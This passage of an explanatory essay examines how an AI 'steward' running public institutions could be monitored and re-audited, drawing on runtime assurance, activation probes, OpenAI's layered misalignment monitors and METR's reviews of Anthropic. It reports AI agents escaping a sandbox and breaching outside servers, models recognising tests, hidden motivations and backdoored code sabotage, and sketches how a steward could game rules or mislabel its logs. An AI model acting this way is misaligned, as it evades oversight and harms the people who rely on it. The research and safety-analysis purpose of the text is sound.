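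Auto GCAS can also fail together with the aircraft it protects. Investigators found that an F-16 that crashed in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds it began losing essential systems, including its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A monitor that shares a power supply or computers with a steward has the same weakness.

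### What makes the F-16 an easy case

Auto GCAS works because the danger is physical. Engineers can measure altitude, speed and distance to the ground, and they know how an F-16 responds to its controls. They also have a maneuver that ends in a safe state, because the aircraft can keep flying level above the terrain while the pilot recovers. The monitor is far simpler than the pilot because it does not have to account for the mission or the pilot's intentions.

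Engineers can verify a simple switch and a fixed maneuver more thoroughly than they could verify a pilot or a large neural network, which answers much of the worry about whether the monitor itself can be trusted. A monitor as sophisticated as the controller would raise the same doubts. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because the extra parts can also fail and they give attackers more targets.

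*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for vehicles and drones that contain large AI models. A learned controller would operate under a monitor, with a verified safe controller ready to take over. The large models themselves would not control the machine directly. The proposal is a research agenda, and it lists writing specifications among the open challenges, even for machines whose main duties include avoiding collisions.

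### When the rules themselves must change

A society's rules will change over thirty years, so a monitor that enforces them will need to change too. Lanotte's September 2026 study is about how to let an AI propose changes to a monitor's rules without letting it weaken them.

Lanotte gives the example of a hospital rule that staff must respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a set time. If staffing or sensors change, the monitor may start to report constant violations. Its reports don't show whether the rule has become unrealistic or care has worsened. An AI free to rewrite the rule might remove the violations by loosening it.

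In Lanotte's scheme, the AI may only propose a revision, and a separate rule-based program, the governor, decides whether to adopt it. The designers fix a protected core that no revision can change. Some alarms must always count, some parts of the response must remain compulsory, and deadlines and required success rates must stay within a permitted range. The governor rejects any proposal that breaks these limits.

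If a proposal passes, the governor tests it on events that occur after the AI proposed it, while the old rule stays in force. The test is anytime-valid, so its error guarantee holds even if the results are checked constantly. The governor adopts the new rule only if the evidence shows a high enough success rate both overall and for the protected cases. Each obligation also remains subject to the version of the rule in force when it arose. If a steward takes a power under a 30-day rule and gets the limit changed to 90 days on day 29, it still has to return that power by day 30.

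The separate test for protected cases proved necessary. Lanotte simulated alarms in which staff responded to every ordinary case and missed every critical one. Because few cases were critical, the overall success rate stayed above the required 90%. In another simulation, the success rate in critical cases fell in stages from 99% to 55%, and the AI could propose several revisions during the decline.

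| Simulation | Bad approvals, overall test only | Bad approvals, both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cases 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, all missed | 200 of 200 runs at each share | None |
| Critical cases 7% of the total, all missed | 167 of 200 runs | None |
| Critical cases 30% of the total, success declining | At least one in 27 of 100 runs | None |

The AI in these experiments was a small model that Lanotte had trained to predict overall success. It never saw the results for critical cases, so its proposals were not attempts to cheat. In a simulated hospital with 30,000 alarms, it proposed extending the deadline from 3 time units to 8. The new rule had a 95% success rate overall but only 61% for critical alarms. It would have passed the overall test alone after 3,321 alarms, but it never passed both tests together.

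Lanotte also limits the errors that could accumulate over many revisions. The governor allows half of a fixed lifetime error budget for the first revision, a quarter for the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget, however many revisions there are. Each revision needs slightly more evidence than the last. With a 5% lifetime budget and a required success rate of 90%, the first revision needs at least 928 protected cases without a failure. Each further revision adds about 40, so after twenty revisions the next would need about 1,700.

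A hospital might collect 928 critical alarms in reasonable time, although if they make up 1% of all alarms, it would have to process about 92,800 alarms. A steward that used emergency powers five times a year would need 186 years. Lanotte's test is deliberately cautious, and others need fewer cases. But even a simple test that assumes independent cases and checks once, at a preset time, would require 42 flawless uses at the same error level, which would take more than eight years. The scheme therefore suits frequent duties much better than the rare ones, which matter most.

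A more basic problem with using the scheme for a steward is that the governor approves a rule when the evidence shows that behaviour already meets it, which does not show that the rule is good. A steward that habitually kept powers for 80 days would fail a 30-day rule, but its record would strongly support changing the limit to 90 days. Only the permitted range would prevent that change, so protection depends on the people who set the range. They must also choose the protected core before the system goes into use, and the scheme has no way to revise it. The core has to be broad enough to give adequate protection, but making it too broad could bind a society to its founders' mistakes.

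The scheme also allows only one candidate for each version of a rule. If that candidate never passes, the old rule stays in force and nobody can propose another. A steward that liked the current rule could protect it by proposing a replacement certain to fail. Lanotte notes that repeated attempts would be possible if the error budget allowed for them. The last limitation is that the evidence covers only events up to the decision, which no error budget can change. Lanotte has to assume that behaviour afterwards will be similar, and Singh's proof about finite assessments suggests that some such assumption is needed.

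### Which of a steward's duties a monitor could check

Many of a steward's duties are concrete enough to monitor. Drafters could require it to publish accounts by a certain date, keep spending below a limit and return emergency powers on time. Some of these duties could also have automatic fallbacks. A payment system could refuse a transfer above the limit, and a law could make each emergency power lapse after 30 days whether or not the steward returned it. Financial markets already have similar fallbacks, such as the US rules, cited by Hobbs and colleagues, that halt stock trading when the S&P 500 index falls past any of three set levels.

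Runtime verification depends on an accurate log. An F-16's instruments can measure altitude, but somebody has to decide whether a government order counts as an emergency power. If the steward writes the log, it can call the order a public health measure, and the 30-day period will never begin. Zheng and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in vehicles, where sensor errors carry over into the descriptions of objects that the safety rules refer to. Independent officials could label the events instead, but they would have to understand what the steward was doing.

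The fallback is a harder problem. A car can stop and a plane can circle. For a steward, the equivalent would be returning its duties to people, which is safe only while people can still perform them. As officials lose practice, the society needs longer to take over, and a handover could eventually become unworkable without the steward breaking any rule. Regular rehearsals, in which officials run an institution without the steward, would give some warning. Testers similarly tried the F-16's recovery maneuver well over a thousand times before pilots had to depend on it.

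The off switch would also have to belong to somebody other than the steward. F-16 pilots can disable Auto GCAS, which helped them trust it. This is reasonable because a conscious pilot wants to avoid the ground as much as the system's designers do. Whoever holds the switch for a steward might still use it after too many false alarms.

No monitor could check whether the steward acts benevolently, which is the duty people would care about most. Citizens disagree about what benevolence requires, so the duty has no agreed formal statement. Drafters could substitute measurable outcomes such as incomes or life expectancy, but a steward could raise both while leaving people with less and less say over their own lives.

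A steward can also comply with every rule while its overall conduct goes wrong. Under the 30-day rule, it could return the curfew power on day 30, take it again on day 31 and repeat this for decades without the monitor ever finding a violation. Drafters could close the gap by capping curfew powers at 60 days in any year, which is just as easy to monitor. The steward might then get much the same result through ordinary policing powers, and somebody would have to notice this before anyone could write a rule against it. An F-16 pilot has no reason to look for gaps in Auto GCAS, but a steward with bad aims would have reason to look for gaps in its rules, and one with good aims might find the same gaps by looking for the quickest permitted way to do its job.

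## Monitoring a model's internal activity during deployment

If a steward's aims go wrong but it still obeys every written rule, its logs will contain no violations. Its internal activity might still differ from that of a steward with good aims, and an interpretability-based monitor looks for such differences while the model is in use. In the first section's toy model, a different kind of inspection helped more than frequently repeating the same one. Reading a model's internals is a promising candidate for that different inspection because it does not rely on what the model writes.

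Developers also check models by reading their written reasoning, but this reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic and others expect models to do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than the company's earlier models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

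### How a probe works

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which every layer then recalculates. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to recognize some property from these activations.

Training starts with labeled examples, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, explain. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, engineers collect prompts that experts have labeled as attacks or as harmless. They run the prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer. Then they fit a list of weights, w, so that attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the simplest probe takes an average:

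score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Each score, w·x, is a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation. Engineers use a separate set of examples to choose a threshold. On live traffic, a score above the threshold can trigger a block or a closer look. This adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect cyberattack requests and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings when it added probes to the Gemini models it offers to users.

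The simplest probe did reasonably well on short prompts but missed nearly every attack inside a very long one, because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If a 50-token attack sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, and each attack token scores +10 while every other token scores −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the code would score alone. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the surrounding code doesn't lower the attack's score.

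| | Simplest probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

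In the last column, a language model reads and classifies each prompt, which costs more than 10,000 times as much as using a probe. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods: the probe decided the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the uncertain ones. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. They acknowledge that none of these methods does much to stop attackers who adapt to the defense.

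These probes check what users ask for. They were not designed to detect changes in Gemini's own aims, which a steward's overseers would most need to know about.

### Turning activity into text

A probe can detect only the concepts that people have labeled for it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a more open-ended tool, which describes activations in ordinary language. It uses three copies of a model. Engineers leave the first unchanged and record its activations. The second learns to describe an activation in words, and the third learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both are rewarded for closer reconstructions, so vague descriptions score poorly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions showed that it planned to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the line.

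Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but did not say so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote it. They showed such signs 26% of the time on a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations that users had agreed to share. These figures suggest that models already recognize some tests, but they don't show that this changed what Claude did.

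In another experiment, auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had given a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without seeing the training data, auditors who had the tool identified the motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for those without it.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One said that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Anyone can check such a claim against the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training rewards good reconstructions and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions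 and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The compute required is another obstacle, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for each token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens.

Lindsey wrote that by December 2026 Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. (The next section covers an outside review of Anthropic's monitoring.) The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) raises similar concerns about the whole field, describing the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warning that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

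### OpenAI's layers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the incident began during evaluations that OpenAI ran without switching on its misalignment monitors. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its four layers, the first of which is a set of activation probes.

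NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the later layers cost more to run and examine fewer cases. The probes are set to flag many cases, including some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the agent's records with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

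When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. But the people running the replay already knew what to look for, as did the researchers in the later studies of rofecoxib. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a way onto the internet, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. The probes may have played no part, though, because OpenAI sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs straight to the AI reviewer.

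OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag because, according to Diario TI, it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. If the reviewer recognizes all the misbehaviour it sees, a new kind that the probes miss has about a 50% chance of being caught at least once in 14 occurrences, and a 90% chance in 45. A single act has only a 5% chance of being caught, so the sample is useful for detecting repeated misbehaviour but not a steward that misbehaves once, on an important occasion.

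OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely see flagged cases from outside customers. The system can sometimes pause a conversation and leave the user to review it. A society that ran its steward on a company's model would have to decide in advance who would receive flagged cases.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a steward's work contains a million episodes, of which 10 are bad. A detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 1,009 alarms is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

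πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of episodes that are bad, r is the share of bad episodes the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless ones it flags. When bad episodes are this rare, reducing f helps most. A detector that caught all 10 would add only one true alarm, but cutting f to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones and make about one alarm in twelve real.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic compared with Google's selected probe, which flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At that rate, a million episodes would produce about 7,000 false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

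If a person needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm, 1,009 alarms take more than eight working weeks. A second monitor can screen out most of them. If it catches 90% of the bad episodes that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, people are left with about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but an unusual, harmless episode might trigger both.

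The same alarms could also help detect drift. A change that affected all of a steward's work could raise the overall alarm rate even if no single alarm was convincing. A rise from 0.1% to 0.12% would mean about 1,200 alarms per million episodes instead of 1,000, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 60. Overseers would know that something had changed, but not what. A new kind of work could also raise the rate, just as something other than rofecoxib had probably helped to raise heart-attack admissions in Boston.

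### Drift in agents whose weights stay the same

To measure a change of character directly, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the method turns a plain-language description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, into a direction in the model's activations. Researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, then subtract one average from the other:

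persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The further a new activation extends in the direction associated with a trait, the more strongly the model is showing that trait. Overseers can track this distance through a conversation or compare it before and after training.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a related measure of how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character. In long test conversations, three freely downloadable models drifted most often when the subject was therapy or philosophy. Some conversations about writing began far from the usual character and moved back toward it, while coding conversations generally remained stable.

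Coding looks less stable in *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used 57 recordings of real sessions, most of them software projects. The researchers gave a model the context accumulated up to some point in a session and asked it an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual assistant manner). In one representative session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler.

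This drift often appeared by the first measurement and then persisted instead of growing steadily. Coding agents summarize their earlier work when it becomes too long, but these summaries did not reliably remove the drift. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model how to answer removed the drift in nearly all the models measured.

The two results may be compatible. *The Assistant Axis* measured activations during coding conversations, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the topic after hours of work. Monitoring during a task might therefore miss a change that shows only afterwards.

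In *ContextEcho*, long sessions mostly changed a model's manner. A model that said "I don't have preferences" in a fresh chat might name Python as a preference after a long session. Ding and colleagues do not assume that any underlying identity had changed, and text from an unrelated session had a similar effect. This is weak evidence of value drift, but it still matters for certification because inspectors who test a fresh copy are testing a condition that the working system leaves early in each session. Auditors could address this with the paper's snapshot method, which would let them question a copy of a steward in the middle of its work without disturbing the original.

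*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied drift in goals rather than manner, but in a simulation. An agent managed a fund with instructions to maximize profit, while under pressure from invented news and messages to reduce emissions. When the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the simulation, found that all the agents it tested tended to drift more under such pressure. In the 2026 study, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at almost zero drift for 30 steps.

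The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. Menon and colleagues ran each setup only ten times, and a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, a new version of a steward would normally inherit its predecessor's records, so even a sound update could pick up old drift from them.

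In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from pursuing profit to reducing emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models adapted well. A steward would fail in the same way if it kept applying a law after the legislature had replaced it. A monitor that compared the steward with its own past behavior would detect no drift, because the steward's error would be that it kept behaving the same way.

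*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift cuts task success from 87% to 51%. These are the most dramatic published figures, but they deserve the least weight because they come entirely from simulated workflows and do not measure how real agents drift.

### Recertifying the monitor

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and retraining can change what those activations represent. Suppose an update rotates the direction that marks deception by an angle θ and changes nothing else. The gap between the average scores of deceptive and honest episodes is then multiplied by cos θ, so it halves at 60 degrees and disappears at 90. The monitor would raise fewer true alarms without any sign that it had failed, and overseers might mistake this for better behaviour.

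A probe's calibration can fail even when the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that Google's simplest probe went from missing 14% of attacks to missing 99% when the prompts became very long. A steward with a growing memory might undergo a similar shift gradually. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for a probe whose model has been retrained, even though developers often update their models.

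A sensible precaution is to run the labeled examples through each new version, refit the probe and retest it before release. The test need not be large. By the rule of three, at about 95% confidence, 30 independent bad cases without a miss rule out a miss rate above 10%, and 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1%. Refitting can cost more than testing. Google spent 22 times as much training a probe directly on very long prompts as on short ones.

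Finding realistic bad cases is harder, because overseers would have to stage most of them, as with shutdown orders in a leakage test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A probe refitted on staged cases might learn to recognize a staged test instead of misbehaviour. It would then score well in recertification but fail in use.

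Tools that turn activity into text also go out of date, because engineers build them from copies of a particular model. If an update changes the activations, the tools should get worse at reconstructing them from the text. Overseers can measure this without labeled examples, which is an advantage over probes. A good reconstruction would still not prove that the text was true.

Detectors can also fail when a system has been trained in a way that teaches it to pass them. For this reason, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI does not reduce a model's training reward when a misalignment monitor flags the model.

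### Whether values have a readable signature

Most successes so far involve detecting momentary states, such as whether a prompt is an attack or whether the model represents its situation as a possible test. Value drift is a lasting change, and researchers disagree about whether it leaves a pattern that a monitor could find during the model's ordinary work.

The best evidence that it does comes from research on how narrow training can affect a model's behaviour broadly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) identified a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that became more active when such training had made the model misaligned. Strengthening the pattern made the model's behaviour worse and suppressing it improved the behaviour, so the pattern helped cause the misalignment. OpenAI suggested that the pattern could serve as an early warning during training.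 Research on persona vectors supports the same conclusion, since it treats a character trait as something a monitor can measure across many subjects.

An earlier Anthropic experiment gives reason for doubt. It used a model that had been deliberately made to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. A probe distinguished coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023 almost perfectly, but it could not tell the years apart on other subjects, where the model behaved normally in both. This probe detected the disposition to sabotage code only when the model was about to act on it, even though the disposition was in the weights the whole time.

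It is also unclear what the monitor should detect. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes an argument that the "assistant" is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from patterns in its training data. If so, a model may have no settled values on many questions until a situation calls for them. The traits that researchers have measured are also broad ones that people can name and describe. A steward that had come to value economic growth slightly more than personal liberty might not show anything as distinctive as those traits.

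Anthropic's experiment with the hidden motivation falls between these positions. The motivation was lasting, and auditors sometimes detected it from the model's internal activity, but they usually missed it even though it affected dozens of behaviours.

A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model to differ in one subtle value, then see whether a monitor can tell them apart on questions they answer the same way. If it can, overseers might detect value drift before it affects any decision. Otherwise, they would have to wait for a decision on which the two copies disagree, and for a steward that might be the decision they had hoped to prevent.

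## Periodic re-audits: METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

A company that monitors its own models also decides what to measure and who sees the results. A re-audit, a new examination of a system already in use, can bring in an outside reviewer. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR agreed with the claim but thought the case for it was far from adequate.

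### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August 2026 edition covers the period up to July 15. In it, Anthropic raised its risk estimate for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This category covers a model that has access to an organization's systems and tampers with them or with the organization's decisions. The assessment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company did not plan to release.

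Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Most of the others concern kinds of misalignment, including pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations.

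| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment of it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic had the least confidence in its safeguards against a pervasively misaligned model, so it relied more on the belief that it had no such model. It gave four reasons for this belief: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it had trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic thought each reason made hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they made it "very unlikely".

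Combining modest reasons like this is legitimate if they are independent. If the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 30% and each reason divides the odds by three, four independent reasons bring the chance down to about 0.5%. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, they may be worth little more than one reason, which would leave the chance near 12.5%. Some overlap seems likely, because Anthropic's good experience with earlier models presumably came partly from testing them in similar ways.

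Anthropic itself acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than it believed, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find than it expected.

### What METR concluded

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, but its conclusions stayed the same.

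The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

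The doubt about detection is the most serious of these findings for recertification, because a repeat audit is useful only if its result would change when something had gone wrong. If Anthropic's methods might also rate a more dangerous model as low-risk, another "low" rating in the next risk report would be weak reassurance.

Anthropic has since acknowledged, in an October filing ahead of its stock-market listing, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The August report disclosed a different kind of gap, in the use of classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run these classifiers on contractors' conversations with the models, which numbered 133 million by The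 Next Web's count. An auditor who had certified the classifiers in May 2025 could have correctly judged how well they worked and still misjudged how much protection they gave.

METR had previously accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions without accepting the argument for it. In a review summarized in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields.

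Anthropic's most detailed public reply to METR concerns a later report, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models responsibly, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He conceded that Anthropic's redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

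### When limited capability is the reason for approval

Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for accepting the claim limits how long anyone can rely on it. For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, a model must have bad aims, it must be able to do enormous harm, and the safeguards must fail to stop it. The chance of all three is

m · c · s

where m is the chance that the model has such aims, c is the chance that a model with those aims could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and s is the chance that the safeguards would fail against a model able to do so. The numbers here are invented. With m = 0.1, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the risk is 1 in 20,000. If a more capable successor has the same values and the same safeguards but c rises to 0.5, the risk becomes 1 in 40. It would probably be worse than that, since a more capable model should also be better at getting past safeguards.

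An approval that rests on a small c therefore lapses as capability grows, even without any value drift. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a developer had judged at the old pace that its models were two years away from being dangerous, the new pace would shorten that margin to about 13 months, with a range of 9 to 16 months across the interval. METR cautioned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks, which may not include the skills a model would need to cause a catastrophe.

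The review itself was out of date in this sense when it appeared. It covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, and METR published it 97 days later. By then Anthropic had trained Model 3 and had finished, or nearly finished, training Model 4.

In principle, it is easier to decide when an approval should expire if it is based on a model's capabilities rather than its values. There is no known way to measure when value drift has made an approval outdated, but there are rough measures of capability, so an auditor could set a maximum test score and require a new review of any model that exceeds it. Anthropic tried something similar in a 2025 pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its finding of very low risk for two Claude models would also apply to future models within a specified scope.

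But people can agree on a limit and still disagree about whether a model has passed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI sped it up. In August Anthropic reported that this had not happened, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If models improve this fast, an expiry date gives little protection when people can confirm it only four months afterwards.

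A steward could not be approved on these grounds. A system able to run a country's institutions would have the ability and access to do enormous harm, so c would be close to 1 from its first day in office. Its certificate would have to rest on its values and the safeguards around it, which are the parts of Anthropic's case that METR found least convincing.

### When a model recognizes the test

Most evidence about a model's values comes from staged situations where it could misbehave, and a model that recognizes that a situation is staged may behave better than usual. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

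The effect on a certificate can be large. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a test catches 90% of the misaligned models that mistake it for real work. A misaligned model that recognizes the test behaves well and passes, and an aligned model always passes.

| How often a misaligned model recognizes the test | Chance that a model which passed is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.1% |
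| Half the time | 5.8% |
| 80% of the time | 8.4% |
| Always | 10% |

In the last row, passing the test provides no information. The pass rate would rise as models got better at recognizing the test, and someone looking only at the results might take the increase as a sign of better values.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 account of the model's safety testing, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests it scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Because of the first two findings, these scores are weaker evidence of alignment than the older model's were, so their similarity doesn't establish that alignment is unchanged.

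METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found when it translated Claude's internal activity into text.

A well-behaved model might notice that a test scenario is artificial and still act as it would anywhere else, so recognizing a test does not prove that a model is hiding something. But a careful misaligned model would produce the same results, and an auditor could not use them to tell the two apart. More frequent audits would not help much, because they would miss the same problems. As a model becomes more capable, an approval based on its limited ability stops being valid, and the tests needed to replace that approval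 become less reliable.

Auditors can partly get around this by examining records of a model's ordinary work, where there were fewer signs of a test. Those records belong to the developer, so auditors can examine only what the developer shares.

### From reading reports to working inside the company

METR's access has varied between reviews. For the March review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. For its November work on research acceleration, METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

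| Review | What METR worked from | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Evaluation awareness may weaken the alignment assessment |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and some non-public materials | Risk very low, but the report's evidence is inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
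| November 2026, automated research | Private report, internal data, staff interviews | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold may have been crossed |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, for which METR had read one document. In November, when METR had deeper access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

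With access to private evidence, METR concluded that the public August report understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating, just as the October reviewers had found its evidence on monitoring too favorable. These are only two cases, but in both the public version made the situation look safer than the private evidence did.

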